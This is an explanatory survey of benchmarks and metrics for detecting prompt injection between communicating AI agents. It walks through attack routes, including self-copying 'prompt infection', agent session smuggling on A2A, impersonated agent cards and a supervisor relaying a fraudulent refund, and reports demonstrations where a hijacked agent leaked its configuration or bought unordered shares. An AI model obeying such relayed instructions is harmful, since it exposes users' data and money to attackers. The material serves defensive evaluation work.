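# Benchmarks for detecting prompt injection between communicating AI agents

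## What prompt injection between agents is, and what a detector must decide

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the attacker places text where the model will read it and the model follows that text instead of its user's or developer's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the prompt, and indirect when the text arrives inside data such as a web page or an email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to a missing separation of privileges. Developers put markers between their instructions and outside data, but the model processes everything as one sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

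A detector is a program that reads a text, or the record of a whole run, and decides whether it contains an injection. A benchmark for detectors is a collection of such texts or records, each labeled with the right answer. It is usually easy to label a web page containing an instruction to ignore all earlier instructions, but it is often harder to label a message from one AI agent to another.

### Agents and the messages between them

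An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, chooses a tool, and uses the result to decide what to do next. Wang and colleagues classify both the instructions and the request as trusted, and the tool results as untrusted. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* distinguishes tools that fetch data, tools that act on the world, and agents that serve as tools for other agents.

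That last possibility arises in a multi-agent system, in which several agents divide a task and send one another messages. The agent that assigns the work is the orchestrator (some products call it the supervisor or root agent), and the agents that receive the work are sub-agents. An inter-agent message is text that one agent produces and another reads as input.

An office assistant might consist of three agents: an orchestrator, a research agent that can only search the web, and an email agent that can read the user's mailbox and send mail. A user asks the assistant to compare several suppliers' delivery terms and email the comparison to a colleague. The orchestrator assigns the comparison to the research agent, which will pass its summary to the email agent to send. On one supplier's page, an attacker has planted a request that any AI system reading it have the user's recent emails sent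 to an outside address.

The planted instructions have reached an agent that cannot carry them out. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes such attacks in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the web page is the source and the mail tool is the sink, and only a message between agents connects them.

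### Where a detector can sit

Hostile text passes several points on its way from the page to the mailbox, and a detector could work at any of them.

1. Tool output. The search tool returns the page to the research agent. A detector at this point reads outside text before any agent has acted on it, much as it would in a system with a single agent.
2. Outgoing message. The research agent writes its summary. The planted text may have vanished by now, or come through word for word, or turned into what looks like the research agent's own recommendation. A detector on the sender's side can still compare the summary with the page.
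3. Incoming message. The email agent receives the same words. A detector on this side can take into account what the email agent is for and whose orders it should follow. If the two agents belong to different organisations, it may also be the only detector that the email agent's owner controls.
4. Proposed action. The email agent drafts a call to the mail tool, with a recipient and an attachment. A detector can check this against the user's request without ever finding the planted text: the user named a colleague, and the call names a stranger.
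5. Whole trace. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and outputs in one run. It holds the most evidence, but it is complete only after the mail has gone.

Some products limit which of these points a detector can check. OpenAI's software kit for building agents lets developers attach checks called guardrails. According to its documentation, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool guardrails cover the tools they are attached to. In the office assistant, the orchestrator comes first, so the research agent's summary would reach the email agent without passing through an input or output guardrail. OpenAI's hosted Multi-agent service, in which a root agent starts and directs sub-agents, encrypts the messages between them. Developers can trace which agent wrote to which, but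 if their own detector needs plain text, it has to work elsewhere, for instance on the function calls that their application executes.

### How hostile text arrives from another agent

In the office assistant, an honest agent passes on poisoned content. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) is an early description of the most aggressive form of this relay. The injected text contains the attacker's order and an instruction to reproduce the whole text in the agent's own output, so that the next agent reads it and does the same. After one agent reads an infected web page, agents further along that never opened the page carry out whatever parts of the order they have the tools for. The infection spread both under global messaging, where each agent reads the full conversation history, and under local messaging, where each reads only part of it. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, so the success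 rates are out of date, but the mechanism remains the natural starting point for any test of messages between agents.

Injected text can be lost when an agent summarises it. In a project report on SoS-VO, a portal for security research, Benjamin Erichson and Zhipeng Wei therefore distinguish an injection, which influences a single interaction, from an infection, which persists through steps such as summarising, routing and planning. They are investigating whether automated optimisation can turn existing injections into text that reliably survives those steps.

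Some developers rely on this loss as a safeguard. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, recommends having a reader agent without tools summarise untrusted content for the main agent, the same arrangement as in the office assistant. This keeps dangerous tools away from the agent that reads the page, but an injection can still reach the main agent through the summary, especially if the summary is free text. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises passing on only specific structured fields, such as a choice from a fixed list, which greatly reduces the risk but does not fully remove it.

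Relay can also start with a user. In Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks played a hostile customer of a demonstration application on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. They got the supervisor agent to forward their text unaltered to a sub-agent they chose, which then opened a fraudulent refund ticket. The researchers had left Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks off, and it stopped the attacks once they enabled it.

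Unlike a poisoned page, a malicious agent can hold a conversation. Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling on Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different makers and organisations find one another and cooperate. A2A sessions are stateful, so the agents retain the history of their exchange and later messages can build on earlier ones. In the attack, a client agent sends a normal request, and the malicious remote agent slips in extra messages before returning the expected answer.

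Unit 42 built two demonstrations in which a research assistant attacks a financial assistant. In one, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its configuration, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not ordered. In a normal chat window, she would have seen only the news summary she had asked for. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. Unit 42 has not observed it in the wild and attributes the weakness to the trust between agents, not to A2A itself.

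An attacker can also impersonate a trusted agent. Agents on A2A describe their identity and skills in an AgentCard, and Unit 42 warns of rogue agents whose cards imitate those of legitimate ones. In the office assistant, the email agent might receive a message that falsely claims to come from the orchestrator, or to hand over a task that the orchestrator never assigned. Cryptographic signatures on the cards prevent this, but they do not stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent, and in a relay, hostile content arrives under a genuine signature.

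Tracking provenance still seems useful. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a paper on the ICML 2026 conference site, lists 14 ways to attack a multi-agent system, including four through messages between agents and three through a manipulated orchestrator. Signing messages and tracking their origin cut inter-agent injection by 91%. The tests covered only one system of six agents, four of which were vulnerable (the reported 67%), so the 91% figure may not hold elsewhere.

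Research on these routes is at an early stage. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) distinguish external attacks, which run in one direction, from interaction threats, which arise from feedback between an agent and its surroundings, including other agents. They found that defences centred on the model itself were well established, but that work on multi-agent interaction was largely exploratory.

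### Why an order is no evidence of an attack

A request to send a file to some address looks out of place on a supplier's web page, but it is normal between agents because an orchestrator directs other agents by sending them instructions. A detector that reacts to imperative sentences will therefore flag many legitimate messages, but it will miss attacks if it has learned to let such sentences pass.

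The difference is who may ask for what. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, sets out one explicit rule. An orchestrator acts as an operator or user towards its sub-agents, so they should give weight to its instructions. The orchestrator should treat any instructions in what the sub-agents send back as information to consider, and it has no duty to obey them. An agent that represents some other party has no authority either.

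Under such a rule, the same words can get opposite labels. "Mail the comparison to the outside auditor" is an assignment when the orchestrator sends it to the email agent. When the same instruction appears in the research agent's summary, it has no authority of its own, and it is an injection if it came from the supplier's page.

Knowing the sender is therefore only part of what a labeller needs. Lee and Tiwari's defence, LLM Tagging, marks a message as written by an agent, which helps the next agent not to mistake it for the user's words. But an orchestrator that has absorbed hostile text is still the legitimate sender of the hostile orders it gives. In the Bedrock demonstration, the supervisor and the customer were both genuine, but the customer had no right to grant himself a refund. That restriction is in the company's rules and can't be inferred from the message. A benchmark that gives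 its detector only the message, without the sender, the task and the permissions, may require a decision that even a careful person could not make.

Web pages are not always simple either. Wang and colleagues describe context-dependent tasks, in which the user authorises the agent to act on what it finds, for example by following a configuration file. They argue that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress such input, but fail when the agent needs it. Agents that work together normally need such input. The email agent, for example, cannot do its work without using what the research agent wrote.

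### Attempt, hijack and harm

Even when the permissions are settled, a label can record that an injection was present, that an agent obeyed it, or that the system was harmed. An injection that reaches an agent is an attempt. It is also a hijack if the agent acts on it.

| Course of the run | Injection present | Agent obeyed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research agent leaves the planted text out of its summary | yes | no | no |
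| The summary quotes the text as suspicious, and the email agent ignores it | yes | no | no |
| The email agent tries to send the correspondence, and a mail rule blocks it | yes | yes | no |
| The email agent sends the correspondence to the attacker | yes | yes | yes |
| No page is poisoned, and the email agent mails a private file to the wrong person | no | no | yes |

If the research agent discards the planted text but a detector still flags the page, the flag is correct when the labels record attempts and a false alarm when they record hijacks. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, indirect injection through tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts. A benchmark made from 100 such attempts would therefore contain 100 positive cases if it labelled attempts, but only 43 if it labelled hijacks. Tests of attacks usually report the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, which measures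 the whole system, including its defences, more than any detector inside it.

Self-copying text makes it harder to distinguish an attempt from a hijack. Lee and Tiwari sorted their failed attacks by whether the agent ignored the text, passed on a corrupted version or took no action. An agent has obeyed the planted text if it repeats it as instructed, even if nothing else happens, but not if it quotes the text to warn another agent. A program that searches the message for the planted words cannot distinguish these two cases.

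Anyone building a detection benchmark has to choose which of these facts to label and whether to label messages, agents or traces. Existing defences differ in the unit they examine. Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, nine locate the hostile text at the level of a message, eight judge the agent's whole context at once, and most of the others work on finer parts or separate instructions from data.

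Session smuggling shows why the unit being labelled matters. In Unit 42's log of the first demonstration, 17 rows of smuggled exchanges lie between the request and the final answer. Someone labelling each clarifying question by itself might find nothing to mark, although the whole trace records a theft. If agents are labelled instead, and one agent passes the order on while another carries it out, the labeller must decide whether both count as hijacked.

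A detector's score also depends on whether results are counted by message or by whole run. If two messages in a 40-message run carry the planted text and the detector flags one of them, it has found half of the injected messages but has caught the run's only attack. If the same detector raises one false alarm in every harmless run of 40 messages, its false positive rate is 2.5% by message and 100% by run.

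## How accuracy, precision and related scores are computed

Benchmarks compute these scores from four counts, whether they count messages or whole runs. A true positive (TP) is an injection that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is an injection that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a benign item that the detector flags, and a true negative (TN) is a benign item that it lets through. If a detector can return "allow", "review" or "block", evaluators must first decide whether "review" counts as a flag.

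### Five scores from one test

Suppose a test set contains 500 injections and 500 benign messages between agents. The detector flags 475 of the injections and 25 of the benign messages.

| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 475 / 500 = 95% |
| Recall, also called true-positive rate or detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 475 / 500 = 95% |
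| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 25 / 500 = 5% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |

Four of the scores are equal because the test set is balanced and the detector produces as many false positives as false negatives. The scores differ in most tests.

Accuracy counts missed attacks and false alarms together, so it does not show which kind of error a detector makes. Accuracy and precision both depend on the share of injections in the test set.

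Recall is the share of injections that a program detects, so a program that flags everything has a recall of 100%. It also depends on which texts count as injections. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues describe a public contest in which 839 participants sent attack emails to a simulated assistant with a mail tool. In the first phase, the contest's defences detected about half of the 362,000 emails that reached the assistant. They detected 83% of the roughly 41,000 emails that got the assistant to call its mail tool. The higher figure excludes failed attacks and any harmless emails that participants sent to probe the defences.

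Recall is measured per text, but a persistent attacker needs the detector to miss only once. Teams that got past the contest's text classifier first made an average of 89 unsuccessful submissions. The average was 506 against a language model that judged each email.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that are flagged, and it depends on how much those items resemble attacks. The judge in the contest flagged none of the organisers' synthetic benign emails, but it flagged 5.0% of 1,000 real workplace emails from the Enron archive. Real emails are longer and contain many ordinary requests such as "please send the report".

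F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It ignores true negatives, so it can be high even for a useless detector when benign items are scarce. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) used a collection generated from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, web pages and other documents. The collection has 175,000 attacks and 1,200 benign rows. A program that flagged every row would have an F1 of 99.7% and an FPR of 100% on the whole collection.

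### Thresholds, AUROC and recall at a fixed FPR

Many detectors give each text a number, and a threshold turns the number into a flag. A lower threshold raises recall and the FPR together. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises all thresholds at once. The curve plots recall against the FPR as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random injection gets a higher score than a random benign item:

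AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of the injection and s₋ the score of the benign item. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on the mix of the two classes, but it includes thresholds that nobody would use.

Suppose detector A gives 90% of injections higher scores than every benign message and the other 10% lower scores than every benign message. Detector B gives every injection a higher score than 90% of the benign messages and a lower score than the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but if the threshold lets each detector flag 1% of benign messages, A catches 90% of the injections and B catches none.

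Recall at a fixed FPR shows this difference. The tester sets the threshold so that a stated share of benign items, such as 1%, scores above it, then calculates the share of injections that also score above it. The result depends on very few benign items. With 500 benign messages, an FPR of 1% means five false alarms, and an FPR of exactly 0.1% is impossible because it would require half a false alarm.

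A tester who picks the threshold on the test set uses information that a user will not have. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) avoided this by setting thresholds on training data. They tested detectors that read the recorded tool calls of single agents. One threshold flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data but only 68% in the test data.

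### Precision when injections are rare

The base rate p is the share of screened items that really are injections. Among N messages there are pN injections and (1 − p)N benign messages. A detector with recall r and false-positive rate f flags rpN of the injections and f(1 − p)N of the benign messages. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

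In the balanced test p is 0.5, and the formula gives the 95% in the table. If the same detector screens 100,000 messages, of which one in 1,000 is an injection, it catches 95 of the 100 injections and raises 4,995 false alarms. Its precision is then 95 / 5,090, or about 1.9%, but its accuracy is still 95%. A detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.9% on the same traffic.

Catching every injection would raise the detector's precision only to 2.0%, whereas cutting the FPR from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 16%. The next table keeps recall at 95% and varies the other two quantities.

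| Base rate | Precision at 5% FPR | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 28% | 66% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |

Most published tests fall near the top of this table. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a base rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

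That precision also depended on the kind of benign material. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary benign traces and 39% of hard negatives, which are benign items that resemble attacks. At the same 2% base rate, its precision was 11.7% when all the benign items were ordinary traces and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. The f in the formula is an average over the benign items the tester chose, so a precision figure means little without a description of them.

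For this calculation, it is better to measure r and f on a test set with plenty of both classes and then put several values of p into the formula. The test set does not need to have only one injection per 1,000 messages. An earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues threw away attacks to reach a low base rate, which made one of its intervals about 2.5 times as wide.

Fully successful attacks were a rare class in the contest data. An attack succeeded fully if the email reached the assistant, evaded the defence and triggered the tool with the right recipient and content. Hashmi and colleagues report that this happened in 0.814% of the 370,724 submissions in the first phase and 0.337% of the 90,916 in the second. A program that always predicted failure would be 99.2% and 99.7% accurate in the two phases, but would find no successful attacks.

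A classifier trained to predict full success from the text of the email had an AUROC of 0.825 but an F1 of 0.167 on a random split of the data. When it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second, its F1 fell to zero. The success shares come from deliberate attacks, so they can't be used to estimate how rare injections are in ordinary email, let alone in messages between agents.

### From messages to tasks

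A user notices interrupted tasks more than flagged messages. If a benign task involves n messages and the detector has false-positive rate f on each, independently, then the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If errors are independent across messages, a detector with a 1% FPR has about an 18% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a benign task of 20 messages. At the 5% FPR of the running example, the chance is 64%. To keep false alarms to 1% of such tasks, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.05% per message.

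Messages in one task share a subject, a vocabulary and often an author, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same tasks. If a 1% FPR came entirely from tasks in which the detector flagged all 20 messages, only 1% of tasks would raise a false alarm. If no task had more than one false alarm, 20% of tasks would. Evaluators need to count blocked tasks to find where a system falls in this range, because the FPR per message is the same across it.

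The base rate also changes with the unit. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an injection, each task has 20 messages, and no task contains more than one injection. Then one task in 50 is under attack. With a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1% per message, the detector raises an alarm in about 96% of attacked tasks and 18% of benign ones. Attacks are still rare enough to keep precision low, at 9.7% by task and 8.7% by message, even though the base rate is 20 times higher by task.

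### Several chances to catch one injection

A detector also gets several chances to catch an injection that passes from agent to agent, and their combined effect is easy to miscalculate. In *Multi-Agent AI Security*, a guide published by the software company Augment Code, Galstian (2026) imagines a detector that catches an injection 70% of the time at each hop, or handover between agents. Galstian calculates the chance of catching it "across all five hops" as 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and concludes that detection at each hop is insufficient.

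The 17% is the chance that the detector catches the injection at every one of the five hops. A defender who stops the run at the first alarm needs to catch it only once. The chance of missing it at all five hops is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so the chance of catching it at least once is 99.8%.

This assumes that the hops are independent. If the same detector reads the same text five times, it will normally give the same answer each time. It then catches 70% of injections at the first hop and never catches the rest, so the combined figure stays close to 70%. Self-copying text like that described by Lee and Tiwari comes close to this case, because each agent passes on the same words.

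Related detectors can miss many of the same attacks, as the email contest shows. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran two versions of TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads an email. Their recalls were 76.1% and 88.1%. If their misses had been independent, their combined recall would have been 97.2%, but Abdelnabi and colleagues measured 92.7%. Both versions read the same email rather than successive messages, so the result illustrates dependence between detectors but doesn't measure it across hops.

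Adding more checks also produces more false alarms. On the Enron emails, four detectors had false positive rates of 0%, 4.0%, 5.7% and 5.0%. Together they flagged 10% of the emails, which is less than the 14% expected if their false alarms were independent, but twice the rate of the judge alone.

Recall may also fall below 70% along the chain. Galstian cites research in which intermediate agents rewrote malicious instructions and removed the signs that detectors look for. Timing matters too, because an alarm at the fifth hop does not undo a payment made after the second. The guide's advice to track the origin of content through the whole chain is still reasonable, but a better argument for it is that checking again with the same detector may add almost nothing.

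### Sampling error

Catching 50 out of 50 injections is consistent with a true miss rate of about 6%, because a detector that misses 5.8% of injections would still catch 50 in a row about one time in 20. The 5.8% figure is a one-sided 95% bound, and the usual two-sided interval extends to 7.1%. For a test without any errors, dividing 3 by the number of items approximates the one-sided bound well.

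The detector caught 475 of 500 injections, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 92.7% to 96.6%. The interval for its false positive rate is about 3.4% to 7.3%. If one in 1,000 messages is an injection, the uncertainty in the false positive rate alone means that precision could be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.7%.

A measured FPR of zero needs the same care. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged none of 825 benign traces, so its measured precision was 100%, but its true FPR could still have been as high as 0.4%. At that FPR and the detector's recall of 76%, precision would be only about 16% if one trace in 1,000 were an attack. Showing that an FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign items with no false alarms.

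All of this assumes the items are independent, which is often untrue of injection benchmarks. Developers commonly write a few attack templates and multiply them by changing the task, the document or the position of the attack. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, BIPIA's roughly 35,000 test cases come from 50 templates. The 84 cases in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, come from two. A detector that recognises a template will probably catch most of its variants.

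If the 50 injections in the small test are ten variants each of five templates, and the detector always catches or misses all the variants of a template together, then the test contains five independent observations. Catching all five is consistent with a miss rate of up to 45% on new templates, compared with up to 6% when all 50 injections are treated as independent.

To compute an interval, the tester should therefore resample whole families. The tester draws families at random with replacement, as many as the test set contains, keeps every member of each family drawn, and recomputes the score. The interval is the middle 95% of the scores after a few thousand repetitions. Abbasi and colleagues did this 2,000 times on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, resampling 117 groups of runs that shared a user task. If many benign items come from one conversation, the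 tester should resample those by conversation too.

The method fails when the detector catches every injection, because every resample then also has a recall of 100% and the interval has zero width. In that case, the exact bound, calculated with the number of families instead of the number of texts, better reflects the uncertainty.

### How common injections really are

The formula for precision requires a base rate, and the best measurements of that rate come from the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches and, after a partly manual review, confirmed 12,075 of them as real injections. The rest were benign text such as tutorials and news articles about prompt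 injection. The real injections were on 9,676 pages, about eight of every million searched.

This is probably an undercount, because a phrase search misses injections that are worded differently. Even so, the detector from the running example would raise about 60 million false alarms on that archive while catching about 9,200 injections. The web data also support the concern about families, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections across all the sources that Khodayari and colleagues used.

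Google has scanned monthly Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The Japanese technology site @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026) adds that attempts to steal data were few and crude, and that many looked like experiments by site owners. The 32% figure is a relative increase, so it does not give a base rate. The scan also covers web pages, not messages between agents, so in the office assistant it is relevant to the pages that the research agent reads but not to the summaries it sends.

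The nearest evidence on text written by agents comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026) collected 2.6 million posts over 78 days for *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*. Of these, 9,247 (0.35%) matched at least one of 11 patterns for prompt injection. At that base rate, the running example has a precision of about 6%.

The 0.35% figure could be too high or too low. The patterns include ordinary programming commands such as "curl -X", so some matching posts may be harmless. The patterns would also miss an injection written in plain conversational language. Gautam and colleagues call the labels approximate and do not treat them as ground truth.

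Instructions in general are far more common on Moltbook. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%) contained language that could prompt another agent to act. If both shares held for the same posts, a detector that flagged every post with such language would have a precision of about 2% at best.

Moltbook is a public forum where strangers' agents meet. Messages between agents inside one company's workflow might contain far fewer injections, or many at once if a poisoned document enters the workflow and each agent passes it on. An attacker who retries can also change the base rate within an hour. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting precision at several stated base rates, for example from 1% to 10%. Even 1% is almost three times the share of Moltbook posts that matched an injection pattern.

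## Tests on collections of labelled text

Most published recall and false positive rates come from collections of separate texts, each labelled as an injection or as benign. These collections take few resources to build and can be used to test any program that reads text. They contain user prompts, emails, web text and tool outputs, but not messages between agents.

### How a collection is built, and how the label leaks

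The benchmark's builder gathers attack and benign texts, labels them, removes duplicates, splits the rest into training and test sets, and scores detectors on the test set. Each step can introduce a difference between the attack and benign texts other than the injection itself. A detector that relies on that difference will score well without recognising injections.

Attack texts are often scarce, so benchmark builders generate variants of them. About half of the 18,363 injections in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) come from three public datasets, and the rest are template-derived attacks that GPT-4o-mini paraphrased. Variants from one model tend to resemble one another. The study's simplest detector, which only counts words and word pairs, had an F1 of 0.996 on template-derived test items and 0.947 on items from real sources. Part of that gap arises because attacks made up 86% of the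 template-derived items and 43% of those from real sources.

Test sets built from templates can greatly overstate how well a detector works. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested a detector that looks for sudden changes of writing style within a text. The detector is part of prompt-shield, the author's own open-source project. Its F1 was 1.000 on the project's synthetic test set, but 0 on 50 newly generated business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections. A combination of prompt-shield's detectors found 22 of the 30.

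Benign texts usually come from different sources than the attacks. Shire and Kim took most of their benign texts from four public corpora of instructions and conversations. If all the attacks come from one source and all the benign texts from another, a detector can tell them apart by any trace of the source. For example, it can separate attacks hidden in long emails from short questions by length alone, or attacks that mention system prompts from requests for recipes by topic alone.

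Benchmark builders often label a text by its source without reading it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) counted all 9,998 emails in a sample of LLMail-Inject as malicious, including any harmless probes. Labels from different sources may also mean different things. The attacks in a widely used set from the company Qualifire are mostly jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its safety rules and need not involve an outsider's instructions.

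Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts in a pool of 18 datasets were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. Removing exact duplicates does not remove paraphrases of the same attack, so Shire and Kim kept every paraphrase in the same part of the benchmark as its original.

A random split leaves other similarities between the training and test data. Hashmi and colleagues also found a drop between the two phases of LLMail-Inject when they predicted which emails would trigger the mail tool. F1 fell from 0.527 on a random split to 0.077 across phases. Choosing the best threshold for the second phase in hindsight raised it only to 0.137.

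### Five collections that recur

The same few datasets appear in many evaluations, either whole or as ingredients of something larger.

| Collection | Attacks | Benign items |
|---|---|---|
| deepset's prompt-injections | 263 prompts | 399 prompts |
| BIPIA, as generated by Hashmi and colleagues | 175,000 documents with an inserted instruction | 1,200 documents |
| NotInject | none | 339 prompts with words typical of injections |
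| Qualifire's benchmark | 2,000 prompts, mostly jailbreaks | 3,000 prompts |
| LLMail-Inject | about 461,600 contest emails | 203 emails for testing false positives |

The deepset, BIPIA and NotInject collections date from 2023 and 2024. The deepset collection is now too small to support many conclusions by itself, since its standard test set has only 116 prompts, of which 56 are benign. Munirathinam added a detector that compares texts with known attack phrases, which raised F1 on deepset from 0.033 to 0.378 with no new false alarms. On NotInject, the same detector produced ten new false alarms and raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8%. The two results are compatible, because finding no new false alarms among 56 benign prompts is consistent with an increase of up to about 5 percentage points.

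BIPIA creates many test cases from a few attack templates by inserting them at the start, middle or end of emails, tables, code and other documents. The tester's choices can give detectors new clues. For example, Fomin used only insertions at the end, so a detector could have ignored everything but the last lines. Researchers now use BIPIA mainly as one of several tests, often to check whether a detector trained on other data can handle injections in documents.

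Language models wrote NotInject's prompts, which are harmless requests built around trigger words such as "ignore" and "cancel". The set contains no attacks, so it can measure a detector's false positive rate but not its recall. Its creators acknowledge that it may understate false alarms on realistic prompts from varied fields.

Qualifire's set contains both classes, and evaluators use it as a test and as a source of attacks. Shire and Kim took 676 attacks from it and 126 from deepset.

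LLMail-Inject has the opposite problem to NotInject, with many attacks written by people but few benign emails. Hashmi and colleagues' final detector had an F1 of 0.995 on LLMail-Inject and 0.730 on BIPIA, but the LLMail-Inject score is a poor measure of false alarms because the dataset has so few benign emails. Testers often add benign text from elsewhere, such as the Enron archive, but a detector can then separate attacks from benign text by recognising their sources.

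### Matched negatives in WAInjectBench

One remedy is to choose benign texts of the same kind as the attacks. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for web agents, which read pages and click, type and post on a user's behalf. They collected 991 texts produced by five published attacks and 2,707 benign texts in the same four categories.

| Kind of text | Attack texts | Benign texts and their source |
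|---|---|---|
| Comments and issue reports | 84 | 806 from Reddit and GitLab pages |
| Emails and messages | 31 | 173 from the legitimate part of two spam datasets |
| Image captions | 298 | 226 generated from unaltered images |
| Other text on web pages | 578 | 1,502 from two web-agent benchmarks |

Two annotators found explicit instructions in 601 of the attack texts. The other 390 manipulate the agent without giving an order, for example through a misleading form field.

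Even when malicious and benign captions have matching categories, other differences can reveal which is which. One model had written the malicious captions and another the benign ones, so a detector might have recognised the model. Liu and colleagues regenerated the benign captions with the model that had written the malicious ones, and the detectors still flagged none of the new captions. This suggests that the ready-made detectors were not relying on the difference between models, but a classifier trained on the original captions could still have done so.

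Liu and colleagues tested five text detectors, none of them trained on attacks against web agents. PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains malicious instructions, caught 27.7% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1%. DataSentinel, a specially trained language model, caught 18.2%, and PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta, caught 9.3%. The remaining two caught none. Counting a text as flagged if any detector flagged it raised recall to 30.8% and the false positive rate to 1.7%.

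Recall depended heavily on the attack. PromptArmor caught 96% of the web texts from one attack but 1% of the pop-ups from another, in which auxiliary text obscured the instructions. GPT-4o recognised 75% of the pop-ups when given screenshots instead of text. PromptArmor caught 46% of all texts with explicit instructions and none of the texts without them. Among texts without explicit instructions, no detector caught more than about 8% from any one attack.

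Liu and colleagues also rewrote the attack comments by hand, keeping their purpose but removing the explicit instructions. PromptArmor's recall fell to 36%. The paper gives its recall before the rewrite as 61% in one place and 70% in another.

Training on an attack helped a classifier detect only that attack. A classifier trained on half of the malicious comments caught 90% of the other half but none of the texts from any other attack. All 84 comments come from WASP, which builds its cases from two templates, so a random split almost certainly put both templates in both halves.

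False alarms add up over a page, as they do over a task. Liu and colleagues estimate that, with an average of 6.7 comments per page, the combined detector's FPR would rise from 2.5% per comment to 15.5% per page if its errors were independent.

### Hard negatives in NotInject and PIDS-Bench

A benign comment can match the format of an attack without resembling one in content. PromptGuard 2 flagged 0.4% of the benign texts in WAInjectBench but 15% of the hard negatives in PIDS-Bench, which are benign texts that resemble attacks.

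A detector can do well on attacks and badly on hard negatives, or the reverse, so results on only one of them can be misleading. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) asked three small language models to judge one text at a time. Gemma-3-12B caught 95.7% of 5,000 LLMail-Inject attacks but also flagged 41.5% of 330 benign NotInject prompts. Phi-4-mini flagged only 0.9% of the NotInject prompts but caught only 17.4% of the attacks.

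On Qualifire's set, the ranking of the models depends on the metric. Gemma had a higher F1 than Llama-3.3-8B (69.4% against 66.5%) but a lower accuracy (64.5% against 75.9%). Gemma detected almost every jailbreak but also flagged 58% of the benign prompts.

Training on hard negatives greatly reduced false positives in one experiment. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA, and it flagged 65.2% of NotInject prompts. After they added NotInject examples to the training data, the rate fell to 0.6%, while F1 on BIPIA fell from 0.770 to 0.730. The new training examples and the test prompts came from the same collection, so the detector may only have learned to recognize NotInject prompts.

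PIDS-Bench can be used to check this. Its main corpus has 35,000 prompts, of which 3,918 form the ordinary test set. There is also a separate set of 1,472 hard negatives. Shire and Kim took 872 of these from public corpora, choosing prompts about security, system prompts or related topics, and wrote the other 600 themselves. A second annotator, who did not see the first annotator's labels, agreed with the first on whether a prompt was benign in 199 of 200 sampled cases.

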